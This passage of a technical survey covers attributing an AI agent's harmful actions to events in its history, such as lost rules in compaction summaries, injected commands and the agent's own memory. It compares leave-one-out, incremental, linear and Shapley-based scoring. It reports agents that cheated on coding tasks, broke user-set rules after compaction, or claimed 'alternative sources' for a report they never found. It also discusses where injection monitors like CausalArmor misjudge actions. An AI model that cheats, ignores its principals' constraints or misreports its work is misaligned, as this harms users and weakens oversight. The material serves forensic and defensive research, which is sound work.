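Summaries lose some kinds of content more than others. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents a task with three rules against cheating, stated only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. They also examined 44 real coding sessions and found 269 constraints users had set before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. These omissions don't explain why agents began to cheat in the experiment, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

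Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly whether a lost rule leads to a violation. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later a request that would break it. None of them broke the rule while it was in view. After the history was compacted once into a summary, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs. Chen then edited the summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rules in 60 per cent of runs when the summary left them out and in none when Chen put them back. A long history without compaction led to no violations, so length alone was not the cause.

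The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs when working from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when working from a DeepSeek model's. These tests used deliberately tight word limits, and the losses were smaller with longer summaries.

Methods that only remove events can't find a cause that is an omission. If the summary left out a rule, that rule isn't in the prompt, so it can't be removed or scored. The investigator has to compare the summary with the earlier history, add back what is missing and check whether the agent still takes the harmful action.

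Summaries also contain information the agent never received. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied 667 summaries from a widely used compaction prompt. By their automatic check, up to 68 per cent of the entries listing open tasks had no basis in any tool output or earlier summary. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. In the summary, this became an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary, and no tool output supported 22 of those entries.

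A summary is therefore best treated as a separate event with its own author, not as a shorter copy of its sources. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar gap when a model answered questions from summarised documents. In one setting, 86 per cent of the citations were sound when judged against the summaries, but only 12 per cent were when judged against the original passages. An automatic checker made both judgements and may have missed some valid sources, and the study didn't test what caused the answers. Still, a convincing link from an action to a summary is little evidence of a link from the summary to its sources.

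Removing or editing the summary is enough to find out what the agent was acting on, but the investigator also has to repeat the compaction to find out who or what put the idea there.

### What to measure

The most literal measure is the probability that the model writes the recorded action word for word. This probability is tiny for a long action. If an email has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole email has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, even if the agent was almost certain to send the table in some form. Researchers therefore usually take the logarithm, which turns the product of 200 probabilities into a sum. Qian and colleagues use this sum. Chen, Wei, Kang and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens so that long and short texts are comparable.

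Such a measure can confuse influence on the wording with influence on the decision. Suppose that without the false assurances, the probability of the one token that commits the agent to sending the table falls from 0.9 to 0.001, and the probabilities of the email's other 199 tokens stay the same. The logarithm of the email's probability falls by 6.8. Suppose also that deleting the agent's style guide lowers every token's probability from 0.9 to 0.85. The logarithm then falls by 11.4. The style guide gets the higher score, although the agent would still have leaked the table without it. Dividing both numbers by 200, the number of tokens, doesn't change their order.

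The choice of scale can also decide whether two events interact at all. For two events, the interaction is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, or

*v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither).

Suppose the target action has a probability of 0.01 with neither event, 0.09 with either one and 0.81 with both.

| Scale | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction |
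|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Natural logarithm | −4.61 | −2.41 | −0.21 | 0 |

On the probability scale, the two events together have a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In 100 runs there would be 81 leaks, whereas adding the separate effects would predict 17. On the log-probability scale there is no interaction, because each event multiplies the probability by nine whether or not the other is present. On a third common scale, the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), the interaction is about 1.5.

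Even the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. If the harmful action has probability 0.1 with neither event, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.8 with both, the interaction is +0.1 in probability and −0.69 in log probability. Two analysts could both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree, one reporting that the events reinforce each other and the other that they partly duplicate each other. A claim that two events "worked together" therefore means little without a scale.

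Logarithms also give great weight to changes that don't matter in practice. An event that raises the probability of a leak from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ scores 13.8, while one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 scores 0.69. Logarithms don't work for the exact values in the support-agent example, because those values include 0 and the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

The alternative is to let the agent act many times and count how often it does the same kind of harmful thing. This requires a rule for which actions are of the same kind. He and colleagues first check whether the agent calls the same tool, then whether the call has the same details apart from formatting. If the details differ, they ask a language model whether the recorded call still fits the user's task. Macar and colleagues had a language model sort responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Language models make mistakes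 in these judgments, and rare actions need many runs. But a count includes runs in which the agent pastes the customer table into the email instead of attaching it, which word-for-word scoring would miss.

The probability of the harmful kind of action is the right measure for questions about danger, such as how many leaks an operator would avoid by removing an event. The log-probability of the recorded text is better for explaining its details, such as why the agent used one address rather than another. Logarithms are also the natural scale for testing whether one event multiplies the risk by the same factor whether or not the other is present.

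### What the investigator has access to

Some of these measurements may be impossible for the model in question. Re-scoring requires the model's probability for a text that the investigator supplies. Anyone can compute this with a model whose weights are public, but He and colleagues note that the interfaces to closed models don't provide the probabilities they would need. They instead check whether an equivalent tool call still appears after the edit. *CausalArmor* uses a smaller open model to compute the scores for a closed one, and a later section covers how well such substitutes work.

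An investigator can re-run an agent through an ordinary interface, but the results vary. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* (a re-running tool described in a later section) that hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. An investigator should first re-run the unedited history to see how often the harmful action recurs. If it recurs in only 60 of 100 runs, a drop to 55 after an edit does not show that the edit had an effect.

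Tools raise a more practical difficulty, because rerunning the agent with real tools could repeat the harm, such as deleting a company's database. The investigator has to replace such tools with simulations. The simulation can return the recorded results for calls that the agent also made in the original run. But without the memory note, the support agent might look up the address in the partner directory, and the log has no result for that call. To simulate it accurately, the investigator would need to know what the directory contained that day.

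An investigator without a simulation can still test what the agent would have done next after an edit, because the model only has to propose an action and nobody has to carry it out. The investigator would need a full re-run to find out whether the harm would still have happened another way.

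## Scoring events one at a time

Once an investigator has chosen the events, a way to remove them and a measure *v*, the simplest summary is one number per event. Leave-one-out, incremental scoring, linear surrogates and the Shapley value all give such a number. They can use the same value function, but they compare different edited histories, and they give four different answers for the support agent. In the formulas below, *N* is the set of all *n* suspected events.

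### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score of event *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

The investigator measures *v* for the full history, deletes one event, measures again, puts the event back and moves on to the next. In the example, A scores 1, while B and C each score 0. This is a numerical version of the but-for test, so it also misses redundant events.

Deleting *n* parts of a text one at a time takes *n* + 1 readings by the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*). The median *WebCoder* session has 153 turns, so scoring them all takes 154 readings and about 56 million tokens. Caching roughly halves the work, because the text before each deletion stays the same. Liu and colleagues also score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only within the highest-scoring paragraphs, and they use a smaller model from the same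 family in place of the large one. In their tests on question answering, combining such shortcuts made the calculation at least 300 times faster in the best case.

Scoring paragraphs first works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On one set of questions, the two had a 0.97 correlation. But the assumption fails when events are redundant, as with B and C, which score 1 when merged and 0 separately. If a group scores high but its members each score 0, its events may be redundant.

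Leave-one-out scores also don't always add up to the total effect, as Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) point out in *MaxShapley*, a paper on paying the sources behind AI search answers. If the email had required all three events, each would score 1, so the scores would sum to 3 even though the total effect would be 1.

### Revealing the history event by event

Incremental scoring follows the order of the record. The investigator shows the model the first event, then the first two, and so on, each time measuring how likely the target action would be at that point. An event's score is the change when it appears:

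*v*(events 1 to *i*) − *v*(events 1 to *i* − 1).

In the example, *v* is 0 before any event and still 0 after A. It rises to 1 when B appears and stays there when C does. B gets the whole score because it completes the first sufficient set. If C (the tool result) had arrived before B (the memory note), C would have completed the first sufficient set and got the whole score instead.

Qian and colleagues, who use the logarithm of the action's probability as *v*, defend the method by arguing that an agent's history has an order, unlike a set of retrieved documents. Unlike deletion, the method also leaves no gaps or references to missing text, because every shortened history is one the agent actually had. It also takes little compute. The shortened histories share their beginnings, so a model with a cache has to read the record only once, plus the target action after each event. For a 200-token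 action in the median session, that is about 395,000 tokens, compared with about 28 million for leave-one-out with caching.

Incremental scoring can give standing instructions and permissions scores close to zero even when the action was impossible without them, because they usually come early and have no effect until a later event triggers them. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent encountered the credential mismatch before it found the access key. If the deletion required both, incremental scoring would give nearly all the credit to finding the key.

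The method by Qian and colleagues first uses these scores to pick out influential events. It then scores each sentence in each of those events by adding two quantities, Drop and Hold. Drop is how much the action's log-probability falls when the investigator deletes the sentence from the history up to and including that event. Hold is the action's log-probability given the sentence alone, minus its log-probability given that whole history. A high Drop means the action depended on the sentence, and a high Hold means the sentence was nearly enough by itself to produce the action.

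When one adds them, the terms for the whole history cancel, which leaves

log *p*(action | sentence alone) − log *p*(action | history without the sentence).

Adding Drop and Hold loses information about combinations. If a history consists of two sentences with symmetrical roles, the sum is zero for each sentence, whether the action needs both or either one is enough. Investigators would do better to report Drop and Hold separately, so that they can distinguish these cases. A jointly necessary sentence has a high Drop and a very low Hold, while a redundant one has values near zero for both.

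Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs by a Llama model, seven they designed and one from an existing test. Four runs showed normal behaviour and four showed undesirable behaviour. In one of the undesirable runs, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring event was an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the highest-scoring sentence in that message was about earning $800. In another, an agent failed to find a report but wrote a training manual on it anyway, saying it had used "alternative sources". The scores pointed to the user's request, which had described the report's findings.

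These results are plausible, but the runs can't show whether the method finds combinations. Five people marked the sentences they thought were responsible, and the researchers kept only those that all five chose. A method succeeded if its top few sentences included at least one of these, so it could succeed by finding only half of a pair. One of the normal runs probably did contain a pair. The agent answered two questions about a document, and both the user's request and the document scored highly, but the high scores don't show that the answer needed both.

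### Fitting a formula to random deletions

*ContextCite* takes a different approach, which is to delete many events at once and look for a pattern. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *ContextCite*, wanted to know which parts of a text led a model to a given statement. Their method fits a surrogate, a simple formula that stands in for the model:

*v*(*S*) ≈ *b* + the sum of the weights *w*ᵢ of the events in *S*.

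The procedure randomly keeps or deletes each event, with equal chances, and measures the probability of the recorded text. After repeating this many times, it finds the constant *b* and the weights that best fit the results, and uses the weights as the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit log odds instead of probabilities, because a sum of weights can go above 1 or below 0 and a probability cannot. They also use LASSO, a fitting method that penalises large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. LASSO works well when only a few events matter, and it can need fewer measurements than there are events. In one of their examples, 32 measurements, each with a random set of deletions, were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Their main tests used between 32 and 256 measurements.

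The fit for the support agent can use all eight histories, plain probabilities and no penalty. Each event's weight is then the average of *v* over the four histories with the event, minus the average over the four without it. For A, the averages are 3/4 and 0, so its weight is 3/4. For B, they are 1/2 and 1/4, so its weight is 1/4. C has the same weight as B, and the constant is −1/4.

| Events kept | Actual *v* | Linear formula |
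|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/4 |
| A | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 3/4 |
| A, C | 1 | 3/4 |
| B, C | 0 | 1/4 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

The formula explains 11/15 of the variance in *v*, or about 73 per cent. It also ranks the three histories that lead to the email above the five that don't. But it predicts a leak half the time when only the standing instruction is present, when there would be none. No choice of weights can avoid such errors, because in a sum the effect of A is the same whether or not the agent trusts the address. Using log odds wouldn't help here, because if the values were 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0 and 1, the formula would still explain 73 per cent.

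The penalty can hide redundant events by reducing their weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses *ContextCite*'s method as a comparison and sets the penalty to 0.01. With the example's probabilities, that setting gives A a weight of 0.71 and B and C weights of 0.21 each. A penalty of 0.0625 would reduce the weights of B and C to zero and leave A with 1/2.

Random deletion works less well for large combinations. If an action needs ten particular events, a random half of the record contains all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average. With 256 tries, there is a 78 per cent chance that none contains all ten, so the action never becomes likely. A real model's log odds may still rise a little as more of the ten are present, but if they rise only when all ten are present, the fit would have no variation to learn from in those cases.

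### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes it as a process that adds the events in a random order and credits each with the change in *v* when it is added. An event's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, so it applies incremental scoring to every order instead of only the one in which the events happened.

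Three events can arrive in six orders. In the order A, B, C, the email becomes certain when B arrives, and in the order A, C, B, it becomes certain when C arrives, so B and C each get the credit once. In the other four orders, A arrives after at least one of the assurances and gets the credit. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, write the same quantity as a sum over sets. In a common form it is

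φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that lacks event *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the events in *S* come before *i*. For B, the only set that matters is {A}, whose share is 1/6.

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule with all four of the following properties. The scores add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(none). Two events that make the same difference to every set get the same score. An event that never makes a difference gets zero. When two value functions are added together, each event's score is the sum of its scores under the two functions.

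The last property is useful when an agent acts by chance. Averaging over the random draws before the calculation gives the same Shapley values as averaging afterwards, so an investigator needs only the probabilities. For example, the two earlier agents have the same table of probabilities but different average responsibilities for B, and both have Shapley values of 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C.

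Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating *v* 2ⁿ times, which is infeasible for a long record, so the usual approach is to sample random orders of the events. A hundred random orders of 153 events take about 15,200 readings and would estimate a value of 1/6 with a standard error of about 0.04. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear formula, as *ContextCite* does, but weights the histories so that the formula's coefficients approach the Shapley values.

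Some researchers simplify the calculation by restricting the form of *v*. Patel and colleagues break an answer into key points, have a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and count only the best source for each. Computing exact Shapley values then takes little more than sorting. But a sum of best supports can't represent an action that requires two conditions at once. If trust in the address and permission to skip confirmation were two "points" worth 1/2 each, the scores would be 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, wrongly implying that either point alone could produce half a leak. Xiao and colleagues replace the language model with a vote among similar passages, so their values describe that vote rather than the model's behavior.

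### Four answers to one incident

| Method | A | B | C | Readings for 153 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 154 |
| Incremental | 0 | 1 | 0 | 154, mostly from cache |
| Linear formula, no penalty | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | at least 154; with LASSO, often 32 to 256 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | about 10⁴⁶, or 15,200 for 100 sampled orders |

All four sets of numbers are correct. Leave-one-out suits an operator who can change only one thing, since it shows that withdrawing the instruction would stop the email and deleting the memory note would not. Someone deciding where a monitor should have stepped in needs incremental scoring, which shows that the leak became likely at step 40. The linear weights give an event's average effect when about half the others are missing, which helps predict what the agent would do with other parts of the record removed, provided the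 formula fits well. The Shapley value suits several parties who must share a fixed total, such as the cost of a leak, and who accept the four properties as fair.

The costs in the table assume re-scoring. If the investigator re-runs the agent 100 times for each edited history, leave-one-out alone takes 15,400 runs.

### Where single scores are enough

If the action is likely whenever one event is present and unlikely whenever it is absent, all four methods give that event the whole score. Successful injected commands often come close to this pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted commands in texts, some written by hand and some optimised by computer, and their method ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. Searching for combinations would have taken more computation and added little to these results.

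Single scores also suit checks made while an agent is running, when there is no time for thousands of readings. Before an action with serious effects, *CausalArmor* compares the leave-one-out score of the user's request with that of each piece of outside text, and steps in if any of these pieces has more influence than the request. The rewriting test by He and colleagues uses about twice the usual number of tokens. It changes all the tool outputs together, which should help against an attacker who plants the same command twice. Leave-one-out could miss such a command because removing one copy leaves the other in place.

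Even a quick check can go wrong when an ordinary action depends on two sources. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice, whose account number the agent has to look up. They built 24 cases in which the required detail came either from the user or from a legitimate tool, while the action and the user's permission stayed the same. They scored the cases with their own reconstruction of *CausalArmor*'s measure, using two scoring models. With both models, moving the detail to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this changed the score more than switching to an action the user had not authorised.

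The transfer to Alice needed both the user's request and the account number from the bank's lookup tool. Comparing their separate scores can't show that the user chose the recipient and the tool only filled in a detail. Ahad and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions. When a monitor raises a false alarm, it may only lead to a second check, but an investigator who treated the same score as a finding of fault would blame the lookup tool.

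### What a division of credit hides

Suppose two events, X and Y, together raise the probability of an action from 0 to 1. Both may be necessary, each may add 0.5 regardless of the other, or either may be enough on its own.

| | Jointly necessary | Each adds half | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* with neither, one, both | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Shapley values of X and Y | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
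| Linear weights of X and Y | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out scores of X and Y | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Incremental scores, X first | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, even though deleting X prevents the action in one, halves its probability in another and has no effect in the third.

Shapley values alone can never prove that events interacted. For any value function, there is one with the same Shapley values in which the events act independently and each always adds exactly its Shapley value. The support agent's values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would also fit an agent for which the memory note always added 1/6 to the probability of a leak. Deleting the note would then remove that 1/6, whereas for the actual agent it has no effect.

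*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with two formulas, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃. When all three inputs are 1 and their averages are 0, every input has a Shapley value of 1 in both formulas, although *x*₂ and *x*₃ interact only in the second. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the second formula to argue for giving *x*₂ and *x*₃ a joint score. *Shapley Residuals* keeps the individual scores but adds a "residual" for each input, which measures how much its effect varies with which other inputs are present. The residuals are zero for all inputs in the first formula and nonzero for *x*₂ and *x*₃ in the second. A nonzero residual therefore indicates that an event's score depends on other events.

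Using several scoring methods together can fail to recover combinations with as few as four events, even though leave-one-out and incremental scores separate the three cases in the table. An example is the two earlier agents that each need one of two messages for a motive and one of two files for a means. The first agent accepts any such pair, while the second accepts a message only with its own file. In this example, both messages come before both files.

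In both cases, every leave-one-out score is 0, every Shapley value is 1/4, every linear weight is 3/8, and incremental scoring assigns the whole score to the earlier file. The linear formula also explains 57 per cent of the variance in each. But deleting one message and the other message's file stops the second agent and not the first. An investigator has to look at groups of events to see this difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such scores, notes that the same need arises with combinations of drugs, where the joint effect often matters most.

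## Scores for groups of events and the axioms behind them

Measuring the interaction between two events takes only four values of *v*. Scoring groups in a whole trajectory is harder because a group with more than two members contains smaller groups that have their own effects, and because a group's interaction can change with the other events in the history. Researchers have proposed several rules for combining these effects into one score per group, and the rules give different scores even for the support agent.

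### The Harsanyi dividend

Game theorists use the term Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, for the part of a group's effect that its smaller parts don't explain. Papers on machine learning usually call it the Möbius coefficient. For a group *S*, it is

*m*(*S*) = *v*(*S*) − the sum of *m*(*L*) over every smaller group *L* inside *S*, including the empty one.

Writing out all the subtractions gives the same number directly from *v*:

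*m*(*S*) = Σ (−1)ˢ⁻ˡ *v*(*L*),

where *L* runs over all subsets of *S*, and *s* and *l* are the sizes of *S* and *L*.

In the support-agent example, A, B and C each have a dividend of 0, because no event leads to the email by itself. AB has a dividend of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and so does AC. BC has a dividend of 0, and the dividend of ABC is 1 − 1 − 1 − 0 = −1.

The dividends of all the groups inside a history add up to its *v*. For the full history, that is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Without the −1, both routes to the email would be counted in full, giving a probability of 2. The negative dividend reflects redundancy, since the standing instruction and the memory note are already enough to produce the email and adding the tool result doesn't make it more likely. If the email had required all three events, the only nonzero dividend would be +1 for ABC.

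The sign is a less reliable guide in larger groups. If a third source, D, could also confirm the address, the dividend of ABCD would be +1, even though B, C and D are redundant with one another. It would be positive because the negative dividends of the groups with two assurances subtract too much.

If each event is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the dividends also give a formula for the agent's behaviour: email = AB + AC − ABC. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove that scores for single features cannot exactly match functions like AB + AC, where two products share a factor. The minimum errors they computed grew exponentially with the number of features. Scores for groups can match such functions exactly if there is one group for each product. For the support agent, the single-event scores with the smallest total error are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, which wrongly predict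 a leak when only the instruction is present. Three group scores, for AB, AC and ABC, reproduce all eight rows of the table.

Dividends also make Shapley values quick to compute, because the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members. A's Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Reporting only the dividends has two problems. Each dividend describes a group in a history that contains none of the other suspected events, and that history may be nothing like the recorded run. Dividends are also very sensitive to measurement error. Kang and colleagues mention an earlier method that used them and failed in practice because it amplified noise. The dividend of a ten-event group adds and subtracts 1,024 values of *v*. If each value comes from 100 re-runs and has a standard error of 0.05, the dividend has a standard error of 1.6, which is larger than any probability.

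### Averaging over the rest of the history

The alternative is to measure a group's interaction with different sets of other events present. Let *T* be a set of events outside the group. The interaction of *S* when *T* is present is

*δ*(*S* | *T*) = Σ (−1)ˢ⁻ˡ *v*(*T* ∪ *L*), where *L* again runs over all subsets of *S*.

The dividend is the special case in which *T* is empty. Each pair in the example has two possible backgrounds:

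| Pair | Interaction without the third event | Interaction with the third event |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | 0 | −1 |

When the tool result is missing, the instruction and the memory note have an effect only together. When the tool result is present, the instruction has an effect even without the note. The two assurances have no effect without the instruction and are redundant when it is present.

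An interaction index reduces each row to one number. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for a large family of these indices. In this family, a group's score is a weighted sum of *δ*(*S* | *T*) over all backgrounds *T*. The indices differ only in their weights, which depend on the sizes of *S* and *T*.

Grabisch and Roubens introduced two of them in 1999, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain. The Shapley interaction index is

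*I*(*S*) = Σ *t*! (*n* − *t* − *s*)! / (*n* − *s* + 1)! × *δ*(*S* | *T*),

where *t* is the size of *T*. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every background the same weight:

*I*(*S*) = Σ *δ*(*S* | *T*) / 2ⁿ⁻ˢ.

With three events, both indices give the two columns of the table equal weight, so AB and AC each score 1/2 and BC scores −1/2. For single events, the first index gives the Shapley values. The second gives the Banzhaf values, which are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 for A, B and C and equal the weights of the linear formula without a penalty.

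The Shapley–Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, requires the investigator to choose an order *k*, the size of the largest group to score. Groups smaller than *k* get their dividends. For groups of size *k*, the index is

*I*(*S*) = (*k*/*n*) Σ *δ*(*S* | *T*) / (*n* − 1 choose *t*).

Another way to compute it for pairs is to put the events in random order, measure each pair's interaction when only the events that come before both members are present, and average over many orders. In the example, the third event comes before both members of a pair in a third of the orders, so AB and AC score 2/3 and BC scores −1/3. Single events score 0.

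Tsai and colleagues start from prediction instead. Their index, Faith-Shap, looks for scores such that the groups inside any history add up to nearly that history's *v*. It minimises

Σ *μ*(*T*) × (*v*(*T*) − the sum of *I*(*S*) over groups *S* inside *T* with at most *k* events)²,

with *μ*(*T*) = (*n* − 1) / [(*n* choose *t*) × *t* × (*n* − *t*)]. The formula must be exact for the empty and full histories. With *k* = 1, this gives the Shapley values. With *k* = 2, each event in the example scores 1/6, AB and AC score 1/2, and BC scores −1/2. The resulting predictions are off by exactly 1/6 for each of the other six histories. A variant called Faith-Banzhaf weights all histories equally. It explains 93 per cent of the variance in *v*, whereas the linear formula explained 73 per cent.

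| Index, for groups of up to two | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 7/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 5/4 |

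The indices agree on the signs of all three pairs, so an investigator would learn from any index that the instruction works with either assurance and that the assurances are redundant. The scores for single events are easier to misread. Faith-Shap gives the memory note 1/6 to compensate for the missing three-event term, although the note has no effect by itself. If the email had required all three events, Faith-Shap would give each event −1/6, even though each was essential. With *k* = 3, both Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap return the dividends.

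The weights matter more on a long record. For pairs in a 153-event trajectory, Shapley–Taylor puts about three quarters of its weight on histories that lack more than half of the other events. The Shapley interaction index gives every background size the same total weight, Faith-Shap gives more weight to medium sizes, and the Banzhaf index puts almost all of its weight on histories with about half of the other events. None of the four concentrates its weight on histories close to the recorded one.

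Pair scores do solve the problem of the two agents that need a motive from one of two messages and a means from one of two files. Both agents had the same single scores under every method. Their Shapley–Taylor scores for pairs are different:

| Pair | Agent that accepts any message with any file | Agent that needs a message with its own file |
|---|---|---|
| A message and its own file | 1/2 | 5/6 |
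| A message and the other file | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| The two messages | −1/2 | −1/6 |
| The two files | −1/2 | −1/6 |

### The axioms

People usually argue for one index over another by showing that it satisfies the right axioms, which are conditions a scoring rule must meet for every possible value function. In the table below, *I*(*S*) is the score of group *S*, and *k* is the size of the largest group that gets a score.

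| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Adding or rescaling value functions does the same to the scores | *I*(*S*) under *αv* + *βw* equals *α* times *I*(*S*) under *v* plus *β* times *I*(*S*) under *w* |
| Dummy | If an event never changes *v*, every group containing it scores 0 | If *v*(*T* ∪ *i*) = *v*(*T*) for all *T*, then *I*(*S*) = 0 for every *S* containing *i* |
| Symmetry | Swapping two interchangeable events leaves a group's score the same | If *v*(*T* ∪ *i*) = *v*(*T* ∪ *j*) for all *T* without *i* and *j*, then *I*(*T* ∪ *i*) = *I*(*T* ∪ *j*) |
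| Efficiency | The scores add up to the total effect | Σ *I*(*S*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(none), over all nonempty groups of up to *k* events |
| Interaction distribution | If an action needs every event in *T*, smaller groups inside *T* get no credit unless they have the maximum size *k* | If *v* is constant once all of *T* is present and 0 otherwise, *I*(*S*) = 0 for every *S* inside *T* that is smaller than both *T* and *k* |
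| Faithfulness | The scores predict *v* as well as possible | *I* minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, as in Faith-Shap |

All five indices satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry, according to Tsai and colleagues. They differ on the rest:

| Index | Efficiency | Interaction distribution | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | no | no |
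| Shapley–Taylor | yes | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | yes |

Grabisch and Roubens used a different condition, the recursive axiom. Under this axiom, a pair's score equals one event's single score when the other event is always present, minus its single score when the other is always absent. The axiom extends single scores to groups in exactly one way, giving the Shapley interaction index from Shapley values and the Banzhaf interaction index from Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf indices also replace efficiency with the rule that if two events are merged into one, the merged event's score is the sum of their separate scores.

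### Why single scores have one answer and groups have several

The Shapley value is the only rule for scoring single events that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) states this theorem in its standard form. Any value function is a sum of simple functions, each multiplied by the dividend of some set *T*, in which the action happens exactly when every event in *T* is present. By linearity, the scores for these simple functions determine the scores for every value function. In a simple function, events outside *T* get 0 by the dummy axiom, and events inside *T* get equal scores by symmetry. Efficiency makes the scores add up to 1, so each event in *T* gets 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of events in *T*.

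The argument fails once pairs also get scores. If an action needs all of A, B and C, symmetry requires each event to get the same score *x* and each pair the same score *y*. Efficiency then requires 3*x* + 3*y* = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. Shapley–Taylor gives *x* = 0 and *y* = 1/3, while Faith-Shap gives *x* = −1/6 and *y* = 1/2. Setting *x* = 1/3 and *y* = 0 also satisfies the four axioms, although a rule that always gives pairs 0 would be useless for finding combinations.

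Each index is therefore unique only under a further condition. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that Shapley–Taylor is the only index that satisfies the four axioms and interaction distribution. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies the four axioms and faithfulness, which they consider more natural than the recursive or interaction distribution axioms. Proofs like these can't settle which index to use, because the disagreement is about which condition to add.

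Both papers also argue from examples. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index can exaggerate interactions. If an action needs all of *n* events, each pair scores 1/(*n* − 1), so the pair scores add up to *n*/2. With ten events they total 5, although the whole effect is 1. The index can also miss interactions entirely. Suppose an agent trusts an address once any two of three sources confirm it. Every pair then scores 0, because the agent needs both sources in the pair when the third is missing but only one of them when the third is present, and these effects cancel out. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single source 0.

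Faith-Shap has the same problem in this case. With *k* = 2, it gives each source 1/3 and each pair 0, as if the sources acted independently. Yet its predictions of the agent's behaviour have half the total squared error of Shapley–Taylor's, so a score that predicts well can still fail to show how the events combine.

Tsai and colleagues give an example where Shapley–Taylor does badly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.2 units through poor cooperation, so the total for all eleven is 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley–Taylor scores each person only by what they achieve alone, which is nothing, so everyone gets 0. Every pair must then get 0 too, because the scores have to sum to the total and all the pairs are identical. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, close to the 1 unit each person contributes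 and the 0.2 units each pair loses.

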